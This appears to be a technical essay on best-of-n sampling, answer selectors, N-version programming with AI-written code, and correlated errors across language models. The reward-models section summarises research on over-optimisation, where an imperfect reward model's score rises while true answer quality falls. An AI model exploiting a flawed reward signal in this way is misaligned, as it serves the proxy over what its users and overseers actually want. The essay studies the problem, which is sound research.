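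For example, suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth −4 and no answer is worth 0. On a hard question, each draw is correct 10% of the time and wrong but accepted 4.5% of the time, so its expected value is 0.1 − 4 × 0.045 = −0.08. Draws on easy and moderate questions have a positive expected value. The program can't determine which kind of question it has, but after five rejections, the question is hard with probability 94%. The best policy is to stop after five rejections, even if there is no penalty for drawing more.

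### Proof checkers and test suites

A proof checker comes closest to a perfect selector. It verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so it doesn't accept wrong proofs, and coverage translates directly into accuracy. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, add that wrongly rejecting a correct proof matters less, because the program can draw another. This holds only if the checker never accepts a wrong proof. If the 5% selector above also rejected half of all correct answers, its unlimited-sample failure rate would rise from 1.0% to 1.6%, because each rejection leads to another draw, which may be a wrong answer that the selector accepts.

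The guarantee covers only the formal statement. Brown and colleagues suggest translating ordinary mathematics problems into Lean so that a checker can verify solutions to them. But if the translation changes the meaning of the problem, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

A test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs, so it is most likely to miss faults in programs that are nearly right. A program that fails on one input in a thousand passes 200 random tests 82% of the time.

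Stroebl and colleagues measured how often this happens on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. They selected programs with the original tests, then used much larger test suites to check whether those programs were correct. In one HumanEval task, the program has to return only the positive numbers from a list. A model's solution converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

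Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from a weaker model. For some models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single sample. No amount of resampling can bring those models up to that accuracy.

Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models have less true understanding of the tasks. But the formula above predicts that a larger share of a weaker model's passing programs will be wrong even if the tests catch the same proportion of every model's mistakes. A weaker model has a higher θ, so it produces more wrong programs for each correct one.

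They also looked for the best number of attempts when wrong programs carry a penalty. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they compared, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. The reason is the same as in the invented population. The first few attempts solve the easy tasks, and the remaining tasks are ones where a wrong program is more likely to pass.

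These results depend heavily on the tests and the model. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. With more attempts, the rate of wrong acceptances rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. People wrote all the tests, but in practice a model may have to write them. If it misunderstands the task, it may write tests that its own wrong programs pass.

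When the same tests select and score the programs, the score doesn't reveal wrong programs that pass. Brown and colleagues used the same tests for both on SWE-bench Lite, so their 56% counts any wrong fix that passed as a success. They also found that the tests for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems could give different results for the same program, although leaving these problems out changed little. On 35 of 122 contest problems, they found that the tests rejected at least one solution that the data set listed as correct.

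### Reward models

When a reward model selects the answer, best-of-n usually returns the highest-scoring sample, so extra samples can make the result worse. When the program returns the first accepted answer instead, extra samples merely stop helping. Suppose one sample in a thousand is wrong but scores higher than any other. The chance of drawing at least one such sample is 1% with ten samples, 63% with 1,000, and 99% with 5,000. An ordinary test of the reward model would barely show the problem, because 99.9% of samples are unaffected.

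Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the quality of the returned answer changes with n in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a large reward model (6 billion parameters) as the truth. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, which then selected among the samples. Researchers use the term over-optimization for what happened as n increased: the selecting model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

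Their formula uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For best-of-n, the divergence between the returned answers and ordinary samples is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Writing d for its square root, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true score over a single sample was close to

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the selecting model. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β). They chose this formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000 and found that its predictions were accurate.

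The decline is slow because d grows slowly with n. If the true score peaks at about 150 samples, the formula gives 95% of the maximum gain at 1,000 samples and 66% at 60,000. Someone using a few dozen samples may never reach the peak, though its location depends on the reward model.

Random noise in the scores is not enough to explain the decline. Gao and colleagues consider a selecting score equal to the true score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. A higher selecting score then always means a higher expected true score, and the fraction of the apparent gain that is real is

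Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, half the apparent gain is real. But the true score fell, so either the noise had a different distribution or the reward model made another kind of error, such as overrating unusual answers.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more training data led to higher true scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using a larger model to generate the samples hardly changed where the true score peaked.

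In newer experiments, the benefit of extra training data grew slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 8,192 responses per prompt and reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain in true score grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over that 500-fold range, √(log M) rises by only 40%. The true scores also departed from a normal distribution, especially in the tails, so the calculation with normal noise is only a rough guide at large n.

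Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how good any selection method can be with an imperfect reward model. Two quantities determine the limit. One is ε², the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary samples. The other is a number C that measures how rare good answers are. If the goal is to match a system that always draws a correct answer from the model's own distribution, C is 1/(1 − θ), which is 10 on a hard question in the invented population and 100 if only 1% of samples are correct. (Huang and colleagues call this coverage too, but it describes a single question and doesn't depend on n.)

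They prove that for C of at least 16, there are cases in which every method falls short of that goal by at least

¼ √(C ε²).

With C = 100 and a typical scoring error of 0.1, the shortfall is 0.25 on a scale where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. This is a worst case, and a reward model with the same average error might do much better if its errors fall on answers that don't affect the choice. But where the limit applies, no amount of computation removes it.

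Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n can reach the best possible performance if n is well chosen and good answers meet a strict condition on how common they are. Under a weaker, more realistic condition, it can fall short even with the best n. In either case, too large an n can make it perform worse.

One alternative to best-of-n accepts or rejects samples at random, favoring high scores but limiting how far the returned answers can stray from the model's usual ones. It therefore doesn't always return the highest-scoring answer. The method is provably optimal in the setting studied and doesn't get worse as n grows. On grade-school arithmetic, best-of-n improved at first and then lost accuracy, while the alternative kept its gains. The user still has to set the strength of the limit, and the method can't supply information that the reward model lacks.

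### A model judging its own samples

The easiest selector to set up is often the same model that produced the samples, prompted to judge whether an answer is correct. This works well if checking an answer is easier for the model than finding one. It can fail badly if the model solves the problem again and accepts any answer that matches its own.

Suppose a judge does that on questions with two possible answers. Its opinion is then just another vote. On a hard question, it accepts a correct sample 10% of the time and a wrong one 90% of the time. The odds of returning the correct answer fall from 1:9 to 1:81, so judging makes the result worse. On an easy question, they improve from 49:1 to 2,401:1. Across the invented population, choosing from unlimited samples with this judge fails on 4.5% of questions, the same as a vote among five samples.

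A judge that reads the reasoning could do better. Brown and colleagues' check of 105 samples with correct answers suggests that such answers usually come with valid reasoning, which a judge could look for. But the check didn't include wrong answers, so it doesn't show how easily a judge could spot the flaws in their reasoning.

The results from Althoubi's confidence weights and Tan and colleagues' error detectors are not very encouraging, but neither study tested a judge that reads and criticizes an answer.

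A developer has to measure how often a judge accepts wrong answers on questions the generating model usually gets wrong to know what the judge adds. If the judge accepts wrong answers to those questions more readily than correct ones, using it lowers accuracy on them. Using a different model as the judge helps only if it doesn't share the generating model's misconceptions.

### Recovery blocks and self-checks

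Software engineers had a version of best-of-n before Chen and Avizienis proposed voting among separately written programs. *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978; first published in 1975) described a way to recover from remaining design mistakes as well as hardware faults. In a recovery block, the computer saves its state and runs the main version of a routine. Code called the acceptance test then checks the result. If the result fails, the computer restores the saved state and tries an alternate version, continuing until a result passes or no versions remain.

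The computer runs only one version at a time, and one correct version is enough. But unlike a voter, the acceptance test has to judge a result without other versions' results to compare it with. *Fault-Tolerant Software* (Hecht, 1979) calls the test a critical feature of the method and presents techniques for constructing one. Engineers also wanted error detection to be as independent as possible of the code it protected. For example, a programmer who forgot the 180-degree case in the launch problem could easily leave it out of the acceptance test too.

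The quality of the acceptance test matters even more when sampling from a language model than in a recovery block. A recovery block usually has only a few alternates, so it may run out of them and report a failure. A program that can keep sampling will eventually find a wrong answer that passes the test, if one exists and no correct answer comes first.

Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall compared checking with voting in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990). Twenty-four programmers each wrote checks for the missile-launch problem from its specification, then added checks to an existing program after reading its code. Some programmers' checks were much more effective than others'. Some checks were in the wrong place and so missed errors, and many reported errors that didn't exist. Combining checks based on the specification with checks based on the code was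 generally more effective than using the specification-based checks alone.

Even so, the checks found faults that comparing 28 versions over a million inputs had missed. The checks could examine the program's internal state, while voting compares only final results. Similarly, a selector can read the steps that led to a sample's answer.

On 100,000 new inputs, voting among two or three versions found as many faults as checking did, but not the same ones. A check that detected a fault did so every time the fault caused an error, while pairs and trios of versions caught only some of the failures from a given fault. The consensus recovery block combines a vote with an acceptance test.

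## The experiment repeated with programs written by AI

Language models have made it cheap to write extra versions of a program, which weakens the old objection that N-version programming costs too much. In 2026, several research groups had models write many programs from shared specifications and measured how often the programs failed together. One group reused the missile-launch specification from 1986.

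### The 1986 specification given to coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents in place of students. A coding agent is a language model running inside software that lets it write files, run code and revise its work. The researchers used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models in total. They asked each model for a version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, which made 69 configurations, each attempted once. Every agent received the original specification, fifteen sample inputs with outputs, and code for the function that compares numbers to a limited precision. The prompt suggested no algorithm.

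As in 1986, a version had to pass 200 random tests, and 48 of the 69 did. Of the other 21 attempts, twelve never produced the required program, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and four produced programs that gave a wrong output. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the 241 output values with those of a new reference program, which they had checked with 82 unit tests.

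Of the 48 versions, 27 never failed. Most of the others failed on a few hundred inputs, and the worst failed on 10,469. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 115 times. This happened 429 times, 29 standard deviations above the expected number.

The excess is less than fourfold, compared with tenfold in 1986, but this is weak evidence that the AI-written versions are closer to independent than the students' programs. An input on which two versions fail adds as much to the count of coincident failures as one on which eighteen fail. The expected number is also unusually high because one version failed 10,469 times. About 85 of the 115 expected coincidences involve that version.

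### The wrong circle

Most of the failures come from two of the specification's fifteen conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program has to find the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many versions instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same unless the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle. In that case, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is larger.

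For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) almost lie on a line. A circle of radius 5 encloses all of them, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the condition specifies a radius of 8, the points fit, but a version with this fault reports that they don't.

The fault appeared in all three languages and in versions from several agent systems. Codex was the only system with no failures in its admitted versions, of which there were eleven. Some versions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro had a smaller fault that resembles the students' mistake with cosines. They tested an angle using a method whose results differ from the reference program's only when precision is limited.

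Ron and colleagues conclude that most of the errors stem from weaknesses in the specification. That fairly describes the angle fault, but not the much larger circle fault. Whether three points fit inside a circle is unambiguous, and the versions that got it wrong contained a geometric mistake, as did the programs by students who forgot the 180-degree case.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that some of the joint failures among the students' versions came from different mistakes. But when AI-written versions failed together, the cause was nearly always one mistake that many of them repeated.

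### How many versions shared the fault

Ron and colleagues also simulated a two-out-of-three vote for every possible trio of the 48 versions. The average version failed on 387 inputs and the average trio on 131. Of the 17,296 trios, 11,844 never failed, and the worst failed on 419 inputs. When the researchers looked at each language separately, they found 419 coincident failures in each of the three.

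The paper doesn't report how many versions failed on the same inputs, but the number can be inferred. The figures fit 18 of the 48 versions failing on the same 419 inputs. A trio then fails on those inputs if it contains two of the eighteen and one of the other thirty, or three of the eighteen. The number of such trios is

C(18,2) × 30 + C(18,3) = 4,590 + 816 = 5,406.

Each of these 5,406 trios fails on 419 inputs, so the mean over all 17,296 trios is 5,406 × 419 / 17,296 = 130.96. The published mean is 130.99, and the difference disappears if two versions outside the eighteen share the remaining 10 of the 429 coincident failures. That pair would make another 46 trios fail, which also brings the total to the published 5,452.

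The researchers also found 121 pairs of versions that failed on exactly the same inputs, which supports this inference. If sixteen of the eighteen had no other failures, they would form 120 such pairs, and the pair with ten shared failures would be the 121st. *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on Jones's blog Shape of Code, gives slightly higher counts for the separate languages, 424 to 426 instead of 419, but the conclusion is the same.

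The inferred numbers also show which failures the vote removed.

| Inputs | Failures of the average version | Failures of the average trio |
|---|---|---|
| The 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| All other inputs | 230 | 0.03 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed nearly all the failures that versions didn't share, but only about a sixth of those caused by the shared fault. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, whose 10,469 failures account for 218 of the average of 387 failures per version. Voting made the AI-written programs only three times as reliable, compared with 19 times for the students' programs. The average AI-written version failed less often than the average student's program, but the average trio of AI-written versions failed more than three times as often as the average trio of students' programs (131 against 37 failures per million). This comparison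 is approximate because the two experiments used different random inputs and reference programs.

Adding more versions to the vote would have solved the problem in this case. On the 419 shared inputs, 30 of the 48 versions were right, so a vote among all 48 would have been right too. If 25 versions had contained the fault, that vote would have been wrong on every one of those inputs. The 17 Rust versions were already close to having a faulty majority. Their expected number of coincident failures, 4.91, is what eight faulty versions would give, and a ninth would have given the wrong answer a majority among them.

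The proportion of faulty versions depends on which models the researchers chose. It would have been higher without Codex, for example. The acceptance test would not have reduced the proportion much, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million passes 200 random tests 92% of the time. A tester would need about 7,000 tests for a 95% chance of catching such a program.

Ron and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single problem and ran each configuration only once. The launch problem may also have been in the models' training data, since it has been in the research literature for forty years. The experiment therefore shows that the same mistake can appear across models, agent systems and languages, but not how often this happens.

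### Two hundred contest problems

A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models wrote programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust in response to three styles of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. The researchers drew five samples for each combination of model, language and prompt, or 900 programs per problem. They left out problems that had proved very easy or very hard for earlier models, and did not test the largest models available.

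The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, as an acceptance test would. They then compared the remaining programs' failures on ordinary inputs and on edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows. Averaged across problems, 66% of the pairs of faulty programs failed together on ordinary inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The figure for edge cases was 72%.

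To measure the effect of voting, Nogueira and colleagues counted a group of programs as correct on a problem only if a majority passed every test. The average probability of being correct was 0.88 for a single program, 0.90 for a group of three and 0.91 for a group of five.

Whether an increase of 0.03 is large or small depends on how much there was to gain. The researchers therefore defined redundancy effectiveness, the share of the improvement expected under independence that voting actually achieves. Suppose version i fails Fᵢ of the T tests for a problem. The calculation treats it as if it failed each test with probability Fᵢ/T, independently of the other versions, and works out the probability P_maj that a majority passes any one test. The probability that the group passes all T tests is then

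R_indep = (P_maj)ᵀ.

Let c be the share of the group's members that are fully correct on their own, and let v be 1 if the vote passes every test and 0 otherwise. Adding up over many groups, redundancy effectiveness is

Σ(v − c) / Σ(R_indep − c).

For example, suppose three versions each fail one of twenty tests, so c = 0. A majority passes a given test with probability 1 − (3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³) = 0.99275, and R_indep is 0.99275²⁰, or 0.86. The vote passes every test (v = 1) if the three versions fail different tests, but not if two or more fail the same one (v = 0). A measure of 1 over many such groups would mean that the vote succeeded as often as independence predicts, here 86% of the time.

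The measured value was 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five. Five versions raised reliability by about 0.03, so five that failed independently would have raised it by about 0.07, to roughly 0.95.

The starting value of 0.88 is hard to reconcile with the other published counts. Of all the programs, 40.2% passed every test and another 19.0% passed the three basic tests but failed others. This implies 68% of the retained programs were fully correct, and the paper does not explain the difference. The comparisons between kinds of groups are therefore safer to rely on than the absolute reliabilities.

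### Why groups from one model score higher

Using several models made voting more effective, while varying the language helped less and varying the prompt hardly mattered.

| Five versions | Reliability | Redundancy effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| In the same language | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.91 | 0.44 |
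| From the same prompt style | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| From different prompt styles | 0.91 | 0.44 |

Groups from a single model were more reliable even though voting helped them less. Nogueira and colleagues attribute this to the basic tests. Strong models have more programs that pass, so they supply most of the same-model groups. Suppose 60 of a strong model's 75 programs for a problem pass, but only 20 of a weak model's. The strong model has three times as many programs left but can form about 350 times as many groups of five (5,461,512 against 15,504). An average over all same-model groups would mostly reflect the strong model, while many mixed groups would still contain programs from the weak one.

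Someone choosing a system should therefore compare mixed groups with the best model available. GPT-OSS, the strongest of the twelve models, had a reliability of 0.98 on its own. Groups combining it with GPT-4.1 mini, its best partner, reached only 0.97. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had the highest redundancy effectiveness, at 0.69 with five versions, but voting lowered reliability for one pair of weak models.

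The baseline for these figures treats every test as equally hard, so by Eckhardt and Lee's formula it underestimates joint failures even for programs written in isolation. The value of 0.44 is a good measure of how wrong an engineer would be to rely on the independence formula, but it does not isolate how much of the shortfall comes from habits the models share. The researchers separated edge cases from ordinary inputs when comparing pairs, which only partly solves this because difficulty also varies within each category. Edge cases also make up about two thirds of the tests, probably far more than in ordinary use.

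### Different failures from the same mistake

Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs for fifteen problems to find out why they failed. The common cause was obvious for some problems. For one of them, many programs took a number of steps proportional to the input size when a fixed number would do, and all of these programs ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with that fault, and none of the strongest models made the mistake.

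In other problems, the failures looked more varied than the mistakes behind them. One problem depends on how values are arranged on a grid. Its 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignored the arrangement. The researchers call this an "illusion of diversity".

For a vote, however, which inputs the programs fail on matters more than why they fail. Programs with the same flaw can still outvote one another's errors if they fail on different inputs, as the students' programs with the cosine mistake mostly did. About thirty tests per problem may be too few to show how much the failures overlap. Fifteen problems, most of them chosen for unusually high or low overlap, are also too few to show how common either situation is.

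### Pairs of programs

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared AI-written programs with human ones. They had fourteen models write programs in C, C++, Java and Pascal for three problems from the Online Judge collection that van der Meulen had used. Like him, they studied pairs of programs, not majority votes.

They measured how many times less often a pair of programs fails than a single program. To study more reliable programs, they repeatedly discarded the worst ones, which lowered the average failure rate of the rest. The table shows two of the results.

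| Problem and average failure rate | Two human programs | Two AI-written programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, one in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, one in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Pairs of AI-written programs consistently failed together more often than independent programs would. Whether they did better than human pairs depended on the problem and the failure rate. Pairing a human program with an AI-written one usually worked best, and in some cases these mixed pairs failed together less often than independence predicts. Human and AI-written programs often failed on different inputs. On about three quarters of the tests for 3n+1, 43% of the human programs failed, compared with 2.5% of those from commercial models.

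But a large improvement doesn't mean that the faults are diverse. Suppose one program in a thousand has a fault that makes it fail on a tenth of inputs, and the rest are perfect. The average failure rate is one in 10,000. Even if every faulty program has exactly the same fault, a random pair fails together only one time in ten million, a thousandfold improvement. The improvement comes from the chance that the second program is perfect. This may partly explain the good results for AI-written programs on 3n+1, because 96% of the acceptable programs from commercial models passed every test.

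Almeida and colleagues warn of a similar problem in one of their results. Pairing human programs with those from open-weights models gave an improvement of more than 2.9 million on 3n+1, but they call this figure deceptive because the human program provides almost all of the pair's reliability. Campos (2026), in *Revisiting Software Diversity with LLMs*, describes both this study and the one on contest problems, which he co-wrote, and lists more realistic problems as future work.

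### Errors in the specification

Contest problems have short, precise specifications, but a large application has many details that nobody thought to specify. *Jas* (Hickey, 2026) describes an illustration program that Hickey built in five versions using Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Four are desktop or web applications in Rust, Swift, OCaml and Python, and the fifth is a less complete browser version. Each version reads the same specification of nearly 23,000 lines and turns it directly into windows, tools and menus. Hickey estimates that the project took him 120 to 160 hours over seven weeks.

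He calls this a revival of N-version programming, but he compared the versions during development and did not have them vote. He acknowledges that the versions are not independent, because they share a specification and were written by models from the same family. The most informative differences in their behavior came from gaps in the specification that they had filled in different ways.

A vote would have handled some of these gaps badly. In one color mode, dragging the saturation to zero turns a color gray. Two of the four main versions then lost the original hue and two kept it, so a vote would have been tied. In another mode, setting black to 100% hides the other three ink values. Three versions reset those values to zero and one preserved them. Hickey decided that preserving them was correct and changed the specification, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong behavior.

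Hickey found that a second version exposed most of the gaps and a third exposed some subtler ones. Further versions mainly confirmed that the corrections had worked. He had to do much of the comparison by eye, and manual testing took more of his remaining time than writing the specification or the individual versions. His figures come from one developer's project without a control group, so they give only a rough idea of what others could expect.

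Jones concluded from this project that the problem of correctness has moved from the code to the specification. This is only partly true, because many models made the same coding mistake, the circle fault, on a clearly specified condition. A mailing list member replied to Jones that models may share weaknesses just as similarly educated programmers do, and hoped for more research before anyone claimed the technique was adequate for safety applications.

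Comparing versions also reveals a gap only if the versions fill it differently. One problem in Almeida and colleagues' study asks for the prime factors of a factorial in a particular layout. On each of 98 of its 99 tests, more than a fifth of the commercial models' programs failed. For the human programs, at most four tests had a failure rate that high. The researchers suggest that the models had trouble with requirements such as the exact output format, regardless of the quality of their algorithms. If most versions misread such a requirement in the same way, they will agree, and neither a vote nor a comparison will reveal the error.

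## Voting across different models and prompts

More samples from the same model and prompt cannot correct a mistake that the model usually makes. A developer can instead vary the prompt, the model or the wording of the question, hoping that the attempts will fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Miller's covariance result implies that variety reduces joint failures most when the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for another. For AI-written programs, mixing models made voting more effective, while varying the prompt made little difference.

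### Different strategies for the same model

Nitarach tried varied prompts in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO 3), a competition in which a program has five hours on one graphics processor to solve 50 olympiad-level problems. The program ran OpenAI's open-weights model gpt-oss-120b up to eight times on each problem, at a temperature of 1.0, then took a vote that gave more weight to attempts with less uncertain predictions. Normally, all attempts had the same instructions, but Nitarach wrote three alternatives, which told the model to start with small cases and look for a pattern, to work backward from the conditions on the answer, or to classify the problem and apply standard techniques.

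The last column of the table shows the score each mixture would get if it averaged its strategies' scores, weighted by the number of attempts.

| Instructions for the eight attempts | Problems solved, of 50 | Average of the strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 39.3 (mean of 21 runs) | |
| Small cases only | 37 | |
| Backward only | 39 | |
| Classify only | 36 | |
| Five original, one of each alternative | 40 | 38.6 |
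| Three original, two small cases, two backward, one classify | 40 | 38.2 |
| Two of each | 38 | 37.8 |

Nitarach concluded that more diversity made performance worse, but the scores are too noisy to show this. The 21 runs with the original instructions scored from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7, and Nitarach ran each mixture only once. All three mixtures scored within one standard deviation of the original's mean. A single run can be misleading, as with a strategy of writing code first, which solved 41 problems in its first run, then 38 and 34.

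Nitarach's more plausible explanation is that the alternative strategies were weaker. Each mixture did slightly better than the average of its strategies, so variety may have helped a little while the weaker instructions roughly cancelled out that gain. Even this is a guess, because the results come from single runs.

Nitarach also argued that the high temperature had already removed any correlation between attempts. That argument relies on the estimator that gives a negative correlation whatever the data. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between samples from one model, so there is often a lot of correlation that variety could remove. At a temperature of 0.5, where varied instructions should have helped more, the equal mixture solved 36 problems and the original instructions alone solved 38. Each of these results also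 came from a single run.

The choice of model made a much clearer difference. With eight attempts per problem, the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved an average of 31 problems over three runs. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved only 26 because each attempt had less time.

### How similar the errors of different models are

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option.

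One study measured how often models gave the same wrong answer, using data from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

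In a regression, pairs of models matched more often when they shared a company or architecture and when both were more accurate, but the relative importance of these factors depended on the collection of models. On HELM, a shared company added 2 percentage points to the predicted match rate, while having both models one standard deviation more accurate than average added 13.5. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company added 7 points, a shared architecture added 8, and the same increase in accuracy added 5.

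Two models with different names may be the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

Matching wrong answers is only part of what matters for a vote. It also matters how often the models fail on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined the two in one measure. They started from error consistency, an existing measure that compares observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. Let c_obs be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and let a₁ and a₂ be their accuracies. If the models failed independently, this share would be

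c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂),

and error consistency is the excess agreement as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

This counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), counts them as disagreement. It also uses the probabilities the models give to all the options. On each question, observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew one at random according to its own probabilities. For questions with m options, chance agreement is

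a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are now the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. CAPA then puts the new observed and chance agreement into the formula for k.

For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and both miss the same 10%. Error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375, whatever wrong answers they give. If each model puts all its probability on one option, CAPA is 0.42 when they always give the same wrong answer on the questions both miss, and 0.13 when they never do.

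Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. On both test sets, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Neither study shows why. The chance levels assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, and CAPA's also assumes that all questions are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that even models developed in complete isolation would exceed CAPA's chance level if some questions were harder than others. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, which is some evidence that difficulty isn't the main cause of the trend.

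Mistakes in the official answers could also make models appear to agree more often when they are wrong. Two perfect models would give the same correct answer to every mislabeled question, so they would appear to agree on 100% of their errors.

### Fifteen models and Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested voting among 15 models on 305 legal questions with four options each. Each model answered every question once, at a temperature of zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a vote among all 15 was right on only 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

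Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together. If their errors had been independent, a majority of these 15 models would have been right on about 98% of the questions, so shared failures lowered the vote's accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

The paper does not specify what the 87% measures, so it is unclear how far the figure exceeds chance. If it is the probability that two failing models chose the same option, the chance level is one third. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, chance would give 56% with five failing models and 67% with two. The models agreed more than chance predicts on either reading, but the difference is much smaller on the second.

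The 98.4% figure is even less informative, because fifteen random guesses would include the correct option on 98.7% of four-option questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵). It is therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that the models collectively "know" the answers and that voting fails to recover them.

Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. Models were grouped more by accuracy than by the company that made them, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the analysis did not correct for agreement expected by chance. Even if their errors were independent, the two most accurate models would agree on about 79% of questions and the two least accurate on about 40%.

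The vote beat the 15 models' average of 74.6% by almost ten points and did better than 11 of them individually. Using a single model instead would have been a better choice only for someone who already knew which models were best.

### Correlated errors and weak members

A vote can fall short of its best member even when errors are independent, if the other members are much weaker. Consider three models answering questions with two options. The vote overrules the best model only when the other two agree against it, so

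gain over the best = P(best wrong, others both right) − P(best right, others both wrong).

| Accuracy of the three models | Errors | Average member | Best member | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90% | Independent | 90% | 90% | 97.2% |
| 90%, 90%, 90% | All three fail together | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 95%, 70%, 70% | Independent | 78.3% | 95% | 88.9% |
| 95%, 70%, 70% | The two weaker models fail together | 78.3% | 95% | 70% |

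When three equally good models always fail together, voting gains nothing, and the remedy is to find models that fail on different questions. When one model is right 95% of the time and two others 70%, the vote is six points less accurate than the best model alone, even if their errors are independent. More variety would not fix this, so it would be better to drop the weaker models or give them less weight. If the two weaker models also fail together, they decide every vote, and the result is less accurate than the average model. *Diversity Matters* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, analyzes a similar case and finds that voting accuracy falls further below the best model's as the weaker models share more errors.

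Both causes may have affected the Colombian test, where the models' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. A vote among only the four strongest models, which all scored above 85%, would help separate the two causes.

Whether voting helps or hurts depends on the baseline. The average member is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise pick a model at random, and the best member is the right one for someone who has already tested them all. Donghwan Kim's *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) uses the stricter baseline, the best member, for all 4,060 possible trios of 30 models. On 356 broad-knowledge questions with up to ten options, the vote beat the best member in only 10% of trios.

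That comparison slightly favors the best member, because the same questions are used to pick it and to score it. Donghwan Kim picked the best member on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, which is closer to a developer's real choice. The vote did better in 19% of trios. Knight and Leveson's acceptance tests could not reliably distinguish good programs from bad ones, but benchmarks often show large differences between language models, so using only the best model is a realistic alternative to voting.

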